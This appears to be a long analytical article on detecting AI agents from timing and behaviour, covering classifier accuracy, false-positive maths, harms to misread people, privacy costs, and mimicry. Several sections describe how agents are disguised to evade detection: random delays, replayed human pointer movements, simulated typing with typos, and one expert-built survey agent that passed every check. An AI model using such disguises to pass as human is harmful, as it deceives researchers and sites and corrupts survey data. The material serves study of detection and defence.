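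*Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a follow-up company post by Lee and Elmore, reports 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly, customers' domains). It also describes sessions that change from human to agent and back, as when someone browses a shop and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. A single label for such a session would be wrong for part of it. The figures indicate how widely Cloudflare uses the system, but neither post gives the error rates needed to judge its accuracy.

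Akamai gives more detail about its model's mistakes. The people the model wrongly flagged as agents had typically opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai's agents produced very few mouse events, so its researchers wanted a model that could work with short sequences. They compare mouse events to words, which mean little individually but more in combination, and used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

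The company expects that adding statistics about the time between events would correct some of these errors. That seems optimistic for the shortest visits, because someone who reads for three seconds and then clicks produces only one gap, and Akamai describes a gap of that length as typical of an agent.

### Which agent is it?

Timing can also help identify which agent is visiting. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven web pages and added 30 human volunteers and three traditional crawlers. One classifier used only the timing of requests, such as the average gap between them, how much the gaps varied and how long the visitor stayed on each page. Its accuracy across the ten classes was 85.7%.

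| Visitor | Rhythm | F1 from timing alone |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Short bursts separated by long pauses | 0.95 |
| Claude | Fast, and much the same in every run | 0.90 |
| Gemini | Slow, with even gaps | 0.90 |
| Skyvern | – | 0.79 |
| Browser Use | Fast, but at a different speed in each run | 0.75 |
| AutoGen | Long gaps between actions | 0.72 |
| People | – | 0.54 |

The crawlers, which are not in the table, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Without them, the average F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.79.

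People were the hardest class to identify, probably because each agent class is one program run 30 times, while the human class is 30 people with their own habits. So a classifier can recognise Claude's rhythm quite reliably and still be poor at deciding whether a visitor is human, which is usually what a correspondent wants to know.

The rhythms also reflect how each agent works. AutoGen, an open-source framework, probably had long gaps because it calls its model for every action. Seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took around 700 seconds, much longer than the others, perhaps because it was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. Kang and colleagues warn that timing may change with the task, the network and the version of the agent. Timing also takes a while to become informative. After the first few requests, the average F1 was only about 0.3, and timing remained the weak point over the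 first 30 requests.

The classifier labelled every agent and volunteer correctly when it used behavioural features such as clicks, key presses and pointer movements. But some of these features recorded which pages the visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, so the perfect score partly reflects the agents' route through this particular site. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) attempts the finer task of identifying which model a browsing agent uses from its actions and the time between them.

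### Testing an agent with a slow server

A recipient can't normally see a harness's settings, but in *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure some of them from outside. Like Reworr and Volkov, they used a honeypot, but they wanted to identify the attacker's harness.

Their decoy looked like a system for installing software on a company's servers, and its log contained leaked credentials. When an agent asked the decoy to retry a failed installation, the decoy kept the request open for 150 seconds without sending anything. Harnesses deal with such a slow command differently:

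- Some stop the command at a fixed time limit, so the connection closes early.
- Some leave the command running and let the model continue, so a new request arrives while the old one is still open.
- Some simply wait for the answer.

The researchers had read the source code of about twenty harnesses to find their default settings. Closing the connection after 30 seconds matched only one of these harnesses, and returning the turn to the model after 60 seconds matched only one other.

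The decoy also tested whether the agent's harness ran tool calls in parallel or in sequence. It gave the agent a reason to check several servers and took a second or two to answer each check. If four checks take two seconds each, a harness that runs them in parallel sends overlapping requests and finishes in about two seconds. One that runs them in sequence sends each request only after the previous answer and needs at least eight seconds. But the model can also produce the sequential pattern by asking for one check at a time, so Pasquini and colleagues treated some observations as conclusive and others as only suggestive.

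They tried the decoy on four harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Their rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. About half of the correct answers rested on suggestive evidence. In three of the six errors, the model's own behaviour led the rules to a wrong answer. In the other three, the session was too short to give a result.

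Besides timing, the form in which a stolen credential came back helped to identify the harness, because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw hide parts of certain passwords and keys before the model processes them. Claude Code always ran with Claude Opus 5, which no other harness used in this test, so some of its pattern may come from the model. An operator can also change a default time limit.

The method assumes that the visitor is an agent, and the experiment included no people. An ordinary website could delay its responses in a similar way, but its human visitors would have to wait too. A browsing agent may also handle a slow page differently from a slow command, so the site would need to measure the time limits for pages separately.

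## How often a verdict from timing is wrong

Pasquini and colleagues knew that every visitor to their decoy was an agent. An email recipient doesn't know which correspondents are agents, so they need to know how likely a flagged one is to be an agent. That depends on the detector's error rates and on how common agents are among the correspondents it judges.

### When agents are rare

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 20 of 1,000 correspondents (2%) are agents. It flags 19 agents and 49 humans, so only 28% of those flagged are agents. If 30% of the correspondents were agents, the same detector would flag 285 agents and 35 humans, and 89% of those flagged would be agents.

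With p for the share of agents, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

| Share of agents | Agents flagged per 1,000 | Humans flagged per 1,000 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 30% | 285 | 35 | 89% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% | 0.95 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a correspondent is an agent by r/f, which is 19 here. If 2% of correspondents are agents, those odds are 1 to 49 before the flag and 19 to 49 after it. The Palisade honeypot recorded eight potential agents in 8.1 million interaction attempts, so a 5% false positive rate would have produced about 400,000 false alarms.

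A recipient seldom knows what share of correspondents are agents, and that share can differ widely from one place to another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms where people do small tasks for pay. Their rules for detecting answers written with a language model, which relied mainly on records of copying and pasting, flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

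Xu and Malkin had no independent way of checking these verdicts. If their rules had the same error rates as our invented detector, we could estimate the true share of AI users as (share flagged − f) / (r − f). That gives about 3% on Prolific and 87% on Mechanical Turk. Only about 40% of the flags on Prolific would be right, compared with 99% on Mechanical Turk. If the false positive rate were 8% rather than 5%, every flag on Prolific could be a mistake.

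### Why test scores look better

A published F1 score can be misleading because it depends on the share of agents in the test. In the F1 column, the same detector scores 0.95 when half of the visitors are agents and 0.43 when 2% are. Agents often make up more than half of a test. Wang and colleagues, whose classifier reached an F1 of 1.0000 with all its features, collected 7,000 sessions from agents and 546 from students, so agents produced 93% of the sessions.

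A detector with a perfect score may also make errors that the test was too small to reveal. Wang and colleagues' test set included about 109 of the student sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would have a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 109 of them. If agents produced 2% of all sessions, that false positive rate would limit precision to 43%, even if the detector caught every agent. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the sessions came from only 56 people.

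Choudhary and colleagues report an F1 of 1.000 for agents in all 30 runs of their own benchmark. The runs used the same visitors and varied only the type of classifier (three) and the random starting point (ten), so they show that the result doesn't depend on luck in training, not that it holds for new visitors. In the same benchmark, a classifier that could only answer "human" or "bot" took 39.1% of the agents for humans, and adding a third label for agents eliminated this error.

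A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a related task, recognising when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

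The difficult cases for a timing detector are people and programs that behave like agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests ways of finding unauthorised agents on company computers, deliberately included "behavioural twins", programs that do the same things as an agent but connect to a different remote service. Two rules based on behaviour each flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads (all the twins and an ordinary software installation) and had a precision of about 0.7. Precision would have been lower with more twins in the test. Any rule based on follow-up messages has the same problem with sales software that sends them on a schedule.

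Better algorithms can't remove all of these errors. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the limit for AI-written text, and it applies equally to timing. If humans and agents are equally common, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between their distributions:

lowest error = ½ × Σ min(P_human, P_agent)

Suppose that reply times had this distribution (the figures are invented):

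| Reply time | Humans | Agents | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 to 30 minutes | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Over 30 minutes | 59% | 5% | 5% |

The overlap is 46%, so even the best rule based on these three categories is wrong 23% of the time. That rule labels everyone who replies within 30 minutes an agent, which misclassifies 41% of humans, and everyone else a human, which misclassifies 5% of agents. A more accurate rule would need more information, such as finer measurements or further messages.

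### What happened with Twitter bots

Social scientists learned about these problems from Botometer, a classifier that scores Twitter accounts from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). Hundreds of academic publications mentioned it. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. Nearly half of the accounts should have been easy to classify, because they belonged to members of the German and US parliaments or were obvious bots, most of which described themselves as bots. Botometer's creators had labelled the rest by hand.

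Botometer's AUROC for the whole collection was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to match an earlier estimate for all of Twitter. The AUROC didn't change, but at a threshold from one published study, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans in the sample were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

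The figures for the whole collection imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%, but 41% of the flags were wrong because the detector caught so few bots. A strict threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that most flags are right.

Botometer's creators replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found signs of automation in one account, whose owner had set it to repeat her Facebook posts. Most of the others had been largely inactive, so the classifier had little data to use. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so some verdicts depended on the day of the check. A later version of Botometer addressed some of the criticism.

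Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They defined social bots narrowly, as bots that malicious actors run to manipulate public opinion, so an account that automatically posts the weather would presumably not qualify. But many of those studies were about this kind of manipulation, and the accounts they counted apparently belonged to ordinary people.

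### Two rules for the same agents

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could at least check politicians by hand. On Moltbook, researchers have applied two timing rules to the same agents without knowing whether a human was running any of them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents tended to resemble their own owners in topics and style. The resemblance would be unsurprising if the owners had written the posts themselves, so the researchers tried excluding agents that a human might be running.

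The first rule excluded an agent if at least three of these were true:

- It made less than 10% of its posts between midnight and 8 AM, US Eastern Time.
- It was inactive for more than 12 hours in a row.
- Its number of posts per hour varied more than that of 90% of the agents.
- It made more than 90% of its posts at the weekend.

The second was the rule from *The Moltbook Illusion*, which attributes a CoV above 1.0 to human influence. The first rule mainly tests whether an account keeps human hours, and the second tests how uneven the gaps between its posts are.

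| | Four activity flags | CoV above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents marked as probably human-run | 942 | 2,142 |
| Share of all 10,659 agents | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Share of the 4,197 agents with at least three posts | 22% | 51% |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because both rules need at least three posts and most agents had fewer. Even if all 942 agents were among the 2,142, the rules would give opposite verdicts on 1,200 agents, and one rule would be wrong about each of them. Less overlap would mean more errors.

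Both rules are unreliable for agents with so few posts, and 1,219 of the 4,197 agents had exactly three. An agent that posts three times at random hours has a 30% chance of never posting between midnight and 8 AM. The data also covered only one week, so an agent that joined on the Saturday could easily have made all its posts at the weekend. Three posts give only two gaps from which to calculate the CoV. The CoV of two gaps can't exceed 1.0 under one of the two usual formulas, however uneven the gaps are. Under the other formula, random posting gives a CoV above 1.0 about 29% of the time.

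Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts is "unobservable". They argue that most posting was automated, citing posts spread almost evenly around the clock, with 27% between midnight and 8 AM Eastern. But the data combine thousands of accounts, and people posting by hand from enough different time zones could produce the same pattern. Researchers also disagree about what irregular gaps mean, since *Form Without Function* treats them as a sign of automation in very busy accounts.

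The disagreement hardly affected Luo and colleagues' own findings. Agents significantly resembled their owners on 37 features, and the resemblance remained significant on 36 of them after the first exclusion and 32 after the second. Misclassifying a few hundred agents makes little difference to an average, but it matters to a moderator, who has to judge each account correctly.

### People whom timing rules misread

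Midnight to 8 AM in New York is 2 PM to 10 PM in Tokyo. Someone in Tokyo who posts by hand in the afternoon and evening therefore has no quiet night by Luo and colleagues' first criterion. Neither does a nurse in New York who works nights and posts during breaks. Measuring the longest silence in each day, whenever it occurs, avoids both mistakes, but it would still misclassify someone who rarely sleeps for long, such as the parent of a newborn.

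Ordinary software can make people look automated. Someone who schedules emails for 9:00 on Monday sends them at a round time, as a script might. Someone with saved templates can send 150 words within 20 seconds, faster than anyone could type. Dictated text may reach a web page with few or no key presses, so a check that compares key presses with text length can't distinguish it from pasted text.

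Screen reader users often navigate by keyboard, jumping from one heading or field to the next without moving a pointer. The students in Wang and colleagues' study differed from the agents most clearly in their pointer movements, so a detector that relies on these could easily flag a screen reader user as an agent. Akamai's model also misclassified some people who clicked one link and left.

There seems to be no published false positive rate for users of assistive technology, and the indirect evidence is weak. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) cites a survey in which screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic feature of websites, but this concerns the difficulty of the puzzles rather than wrong verdicts from timing. Friendly Captcha's *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility* claims that screen reader extensions and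 unusual browser settings can trap people in repeated checks by Cloudflare's Turnstile. However, Friendly Captcha sells a competing product and gives no figures.

Average error rates are a poor guide for any of these groups. Wang and colleagues tested only students, so their results don't show how a night-shift worker or someone who dictates would have scored. The differences between groups can be large, as research on detecting AI-written text shows. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. A later study by another team found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers with detectors built for one particular exam, which suggests that developers can reduce these errors when they know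 whom they will be testing.

People who paste AI-drafted text are a harder case. The right verdict isn't clear, because the AI wrote the words but a person decided to send them. Pasting alone is a poor criterion, since 30.7% of the responses in Xu and Malkin's survey involved at least one copy or paste. Their rules required more, such as copying the survey's text and pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere. Verdicts based on how often people switched browser tabs matched those rules in 79.9% of cases, but the F1 was only 0.545, and people switch tabs for many other reasons.

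Text detectors have similar trouble with mixed authorship. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a commercial detector, had a very low false positive rate when only its "AI" label counted as AI use. Counting "mixed" as well and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

### What a mistake costs

How certain a recipient needs to be depends on what happens to the person they flag. If P is the probability that a correspondent is an agent, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

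P > w / (w + m)

where w is the cost of acting against a human by mistake and m is the cost of missing an agent. The cost ratios in this table are invented. The last column gives the share of agents at which a flag from our detector would provide enough certainty.

| Action | w / m | Certainty needed | Share of agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a survey response | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Move an email to the spam folder | 10 | 91% | 34% |
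| Suspend a forum account | 30 | 97% | 61% |
| Accuse someone publicly | 100 | 99% | 84% |

A recipient can easily reverse a spam filter's mistake by checking the spam folder, but the mistake is easy to miss because the sender doesn't know the message is there. If the recipient overlooks a job application, the applicant never gets an answer.

In a survey, a false positive does more harm to the participant if the researchers also withhold payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected, so anyone they wrongly flagged was still paid, though the researchers lost that person's data. *Effective Recruitment or Bot Attack?* describes a study in which the researchers refused payment because they suspected fraud, and then received abusive messages. The messages don't prove that the senders were honest, but any who were had gone unpaid for their work.

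Excluding responses can also distort a survey's results if the mistakes fall mainly on one group. In one survey described in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), an AI-text detector flagged ten responses that the researchers had judged legitimate by hand, nine of them as 100% AI-generated. Nobody knew for certain which judgment was right. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* also lacked confirmed answers and had to rely on careful manual review instead.

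A moderator can often hold a post for review or ask the account holder a question instead of suspending the account. A public accusation is much harder to take back, and the accused may have no way to prove that they typed something themselves. Schnell warns that a number such as "98% AI-generated" can quickly become an accusation even though it may not be a probability. Some detectors' percentages are rescaled scores, and others estimate how much of a text looks machine-written.

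Combining signals would help if their errors were independent. Flags from two independent detectors like ours would multiply the odds that a correspondent is an agent by 19 × 19 = 361, so if 2% of correspondents were agents, 88% of those flagged by both would be agents. But timing tests rarely have independent errors. A person who schedules prewritten emails sends them at round times and at regular intervals, and so fails both tests for the same harmless reason. Evidence of a different kind adds more, as when Poldrack learned from David Epstein's office that Epstein hadn't written the emails.

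### The privacy cost of recording behaviour

A site that looks for 20 agents among 1,000 visitors also has to monitor the other 980, who are people. This monitoring can be very detailed. Xu and Malkin logged key presses, mouse activity, switches between tabs, and the text that participants copied or pasted. They disclosed in the consent form that they would record what participants typed and where they clicked, and an ethics board approved the study. Ordinary website visitors may not know that a script is recording the same things.

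Such a script can record text that a person decided not to send. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", part of ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting. The researchers had this good evidence of AI use only because they recorded deleted text. The same log would also keep an angry sentence that someone thought better of, or a medical detail they decided to leave out.

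Timing can reveal information about a person even without the text of their messages. Typing rhythm differs enough between people that some security systems use it to verify account holders, so a log kept to distinguish humans from agents could also help identify the same person on another site. A test for sleep gaps requires a record of when each person is awake. In a separate analysis of what agents disclosed about their owners, Luo and colleagues classed daily routines and sleep schedules as sensitive information, but in the least sensitive of three tiers, because the risk comes mainly from combining them with other data.

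Sites can collect less data by comparing the number of key presses in each field with the length of the text. A script could calculate both numbers in the browser without sending the text anywhere. Recording only the rhythm of typing, as Precursor does, also keeps the content of a message private, though the rhythm can still help identify its author.

People who refuse monitoring may also look suspicious. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in one version of their survey, 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, and the researchers suspected these participants had tampered with the script. A visitor who blocks scripts to protect their privacy would also produce no keystroke data.

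## Whether the signals survive deliberate mimicry

Night-shift workers and screen reader users may look like agents by accident. An operator can also use mimicry, deliberately shaping an agent's timing and behaviour to resemble a person's. Most of the detection scores so far come from agents that did not use mimicry, including the seven browsing agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

### How close an imitation has to be

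If an agent's timing has exactly the same distribution as people's timing, no timing test can tell them apart better than a coin toss. But the match must include the order of the intervals as well as their lengths, and how they vary with the hour and the message. An agent that takes as long to answer "Thanks!" as a difficult question doesn't match, even if each delay is plausible on its own.

A crude imitation of human timing may match only the average and spread of reaction times. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspected case of this in an online experiment with 39 participants. The experiment used a Posner cueing task, which measures how quickly people react to a target after a cue hints at where it will appear. Van der Stigchel and colleagues simulated bots by drawing each reaction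 time independently from a bell curve with the real data's mean and standard deviation. Several participants' records looked more like these simulations than like human performance.

People's reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and each response can affect the next, so delays drawn from a bell curve imitate them poorly if the record is long enough. Times that resemble a bell curve don't prove that any participant was a bot, however, and a short script could produce them without a language model.

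If an imitation is good but slightly off, a long record can still expose it. Suppose that the natural logarithms of people's reply times have a standard deviation of 1, and that an agent's logarithms have the same spread but a mean 0.2 higher. If people's median is 47 minutes, as in the Yahoo data, the agent's is 57. A single reply reveals almost nothing, because about two-thirds of human replies take between 17 minutes and a little over two hours. A detector that averages the logarithms of n replies has

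AUROC = Φ(0.2 / (s × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of such an average. Here s = 1/√n. One reply gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, but 100 replies give 0.92. If the agent's mean were only 0.1 too high, the detector would need 400 replies to do as well. A mail provider might have that many. The recipient of an ordinary email thread, which typically contains one reply, does not.

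This calculation wrongly assumes that all people have the same typical reply time. If people's averages instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and agents' averages vary by the same amount because their operators choose different settings, then s = √(0.25 + 1/n), and the result is very different.

| Replies observed | AUROC if individuals are all alike | AUROC if individuals differ |
|---|---|---|
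| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

More replies give a more exact estimate of this correspondent's average reply time, but individuals differ, so that average could still belong to a slowish person or a typical agent. In this example, about a third of people naturally reply more slowly than the typical agent. Even with an endless record, a random agent would be slower on average than a random person only 61% of the time.

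Detection is easier if the detector has an earlier record of the same person. It is also easier if the agents all come from one popular product with a single delay setting than if each agent has its own. The agents' averages then cluster around 0.2 while people's still vary, and a rule that flags averages close to 0.2 reaches an AUROC of about 0.89 with 100 replies.

The limit of 0.61 applies only to average reply time. Other features, such as activity at night or the order of the intervals, could add information, although each also varies between people.

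### Random delays

An operator could try to hide an agent's rhythm by adding random delays. *Known By Their Actions* tests this on a related problem, identifying which of 14 language models controls a website's visitor when the visitor is already known to be an agent. Someone running a malicious site could use this to choose an attack that works on that model. The data contained no human visitors, so the results concern differences between models, not between agents and people.

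All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, and worked from screenshots. Each attempted 1,050 tasks, answering questions using Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. A script on the page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records.

The best classifier's average F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The abstract's figure of 96% is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set. The lowest score for any model was 45%. The most useful features mostly measured tempo, such as how much the gaps between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the wait before the first action.

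The researchers then inserted random delays between actions. A classifier trained on the original sessions performed much worse as the delays grew. When they retrained it on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its performance.

In an invented example, one model averages three seconds between clicks and another four, so a classifier puts its boundary at 3.5. If both models then wait an extra zero to five seconds at random before each click, their averages rise to 5.5 and 6.5 seconds, and the classifier attributes both to the slower model. But the averages are still one second apart, and over 50 clicks the random delays typically move each model's average only about 0.2 seconds from its new value. A classifier that has learned the new averages can therefore tell the models apart again.

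The retrained classifier also relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked and how many of their clicks were on links. Its recovery is therefore only partly evidence that the timing signals survived the delays.

A second disguise had a similar result. The researchers gave four models a fixed procedure for shopping, with steps such as starting with one short search and inspecting the results in order. The F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier on sessions that followed the procedure raised its F1 to 0.96.

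These recoveries depended on labelled examples of the disguised agents. The researchers had produced the sessions themselves, so they knew which model was behind each one. Retraining then took about three seconds. A website could get examples of a commercial product by running it, but examples of an agent with private settings would be harder to get. If that agent's disguise works, the website will probably label its visits as human and may train its next classifier on those mislabelled visits. *Known By Their Actions* acknowledges that a private or changing procedure might increase the amount of data the site needs.

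An operator can also disrupt identification without intending to. When the classifier was trained on six models in one harness and tested on the same models in another, its F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the level of guessing. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia sessions did badly on Amazon sessions, and vice versa.

It isn't clear whether the random delays made any of these agents look more human. The delays hid one model among 13 others until the classifier adapted. A detector that compares agents with people might recognise the delayed agents just as easily.

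### Human pointer movements on an agent's clicks

Choudhary and colleagues compared agents with people, using 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Their two-class classifier ("human" or "bot") mistook 39.1% of the agent sessions for human ones. They also trained three other classifiers on human sessions and simulated bots. Two of these misclassified 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human. The third detected every agent session, mainly because the sessions lacked scroll events and other signs of a physical mouse.

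Choudhary and colleagues attribute these errors to the missing "agent" label. But the three-class detectors, which made no such errors, were also trained on real agent sessions, and the two-class detectors were not. The researchers also note that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The examples of agents may therefore have mattered more than the extra label. If so, a kind of agent that no one has recorded yet would be harder to detect.

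The researchers also tested five levels of imitation.

| Level | What resembled a person | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1,025 |
| Rule-based | Curved pointer paths, length of clicks, irregular pauses | 150 |
| Generated | Pointer paths from a model trained on human movements | 300 |
| Generated, with timing | The same, plus slight tremor and human-like timing | 300 |
| Replay | Recorded human pointer movements and human-like timing | 524 |

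The three-class detector identified every session as an agent at every level of imitation. The 1,274 sessions with some imitation are the better test, because the unmodified sessions included ones the detector had trained on.

Replaying human movements failed because the page recorded more than movements. The agent controlled the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program, which sent clicks and scrolls as software commands. A person using a mouse produces a continuous stream of small pointer and wheel events, and much of this stream was missing even when the pointer's path looked human. The frequency of pointer movements and the variation in click length were together enough to catch all the agents without flagging anyone else.

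The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, whereas the agents filled in forms, read articles and logged in to websites. Choudhary and colleagues therefore removed features that depended on typing or scrolling, and still detected every agent. But they kept the rate of pointer movements, which also depends on the task. Someone solving a visual puzzle moves the mouse almost constantly, while someone reading an article may not touch it for a minute. The study would be more convincing if people had done the same ten tasks as the agents.

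This signal could disappear if the automation software changes. Choudhary and colleagues expect that their detector would miss agents whose input goes through the computer's operating system instead of the browser's control channel. Such agents already exist, but the study did not test them. An update to Playwright that made its events more complete could also make the detector suddenly miss all agents that use it, whether or not their operators wanted to hide them.

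In that case, the pauses for inference might become useful again. The study can't show how useful they would be, because its detectors worked without them. New software could also leave new traces, but a website could find those only with recordings of the changed agents.

### Agents that take surveys

Online surveys provide the best evidence on agents that try to pass as people, because the platforms pay human participants and researchers have built agents to test the checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and answered as an invented person with a particular age, income and education. The agent simulated reading times to match that person's education, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed its answers one key at a time, making and correcting typos.

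The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions that catch careless participants and simple bots. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. But these checks test only the answers, not how quickly they were entered, so the pass rate is no evidence that the agent's simulated timing was convincing.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) measured timing in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Nine agents each took the same survey 40 times, with instructions to vary their pace by answering some questions quickly and pausing before others. The survey asked for five words or short phrases that came to mind about AI, each in a separate text box. The table's last column gives the range of the median times for the five boxes.

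| Agent | Harness | Whole survey | One text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | Nanobrowser | 627 s | 3.3–3.6 s |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Nanobrowser | 555 s | 3.1–3.6 s |
| Ministral 3 | Nanobrowser | 305 s | 3.0–3.2 s |
| GPT-4o | Nanobrowser | 163 s | 3.1–3.4 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nanobrowser | 145 s | 3.2–3.4 s |
| GPT Agent | Its own | 486 s | 6.4–35.4 s |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Its own | 453 s | 0.1–6.1 s |
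| Perplexity Comet | Its own | 416 s | 3.5–22.9 s |
| Browser Use | Its own | 69 s | 0.4–3.0 s |

The five models run in Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension, took very different times to finish the survey, but all spent about three seconds in each box. This suggests that Nanobrowser set the time in each box, and that telling the model to vary its pace had little effect. Medians can hide some variation between runs, but five different models are unlikely to have all chosen three seconds.

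Three seconds is also a reasonable time for a person to type a word. The agents with freely downloadable models (the first three in the table) were closer to human response times than the commercial agents in the last four rows. The survey's pay implies the researchers expected people to take about five minutes, and one of the three, Ministral 3, took almost exactly that. These three agents ran on the researchers' own computer, so their pace may be due more to the hardware than to any skill at imitation.

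No single check caught all nine agents. Comet and GPT Agent tried to paste text in every run despite instructions not to, while the Nanobrowser agents never did.

Rilla and colleagues conclude that written answers distinguished agents from people much better than behaviour did. Some of this difference comes from their distance measure, which adds up squared differences over every dimension. They represented each text by 1,024 numbers but a completion time by only one. A text distance of 21 therefore corresponds to an average difference of about 0.66 standard deviations per dimension, while a completion time that differed by the same amount would give a distance of only 0.66. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between agents on the same measure, so their finding about which agents had the most humanlike timing still stands.

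Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of mimicry in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to participants on seven online platforms, and to several kinds of agent. Their most effective check was a set of typing rules, which flagged answers with unusually fast or uniform typing, too few key presses, or suspicious pasting.

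| Who took the survey | Share that the typing rules flagged |
|---|---|
| People, in person | 0% |
| Participants on Prolific | 1.5% |
| Participants on Mechanical Turk | 37.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% |
| Commercial agents with a person's help | 63% to 100% |
| Six agents by experts who did not know the checks | 100% |
| One agent by an expert who knew the checks | 0% |

The six experts tried to avoid detection and failed completely. The seventh expert knew all the checks and could test the agent on the actual survey while building it. After this expert had repeatedly improved the agent, neither the typing rules nor the other checks it attempted ever flagged it. The expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector. Only one expert had this advantage, so the result doesn't establish how hard it would be for others, but it suggests that a detector's performance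 depends heavily on whether agent designers can study it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their checks.

The undetected agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, while people took 8.2. The extra time might have been a clue, though a person who took a phone call during the survey could be just as slow. The agent cost $6.23 to run and a participant would have earned $1, so an operator who wants to earn money from surveys would lose more than $5 each time.

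The low pay would not deter someone who wants to change a survey's result. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost $324. The attacker would still need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the survey.

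Rilla and colleagues argue that cost is becoming a weaker barrier because agents with downloadable models have no usage fees beyond electricity. But these are not the agents that evaded the typing rules. Zhang and colleagues also tested an open-source harness, and their checks caught it every time. So far, neither group has shown that the same agent can be both cheap and undetectable.

Evidence that agents could take surveys does not show that many do. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found they were not yet doing so, and quotes an outside researcher who called the study rigorous. Two of the study's researchers work for Prolific. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom also works for Prolific, argue that Westwood and others overstated the danger and confused several different risks.

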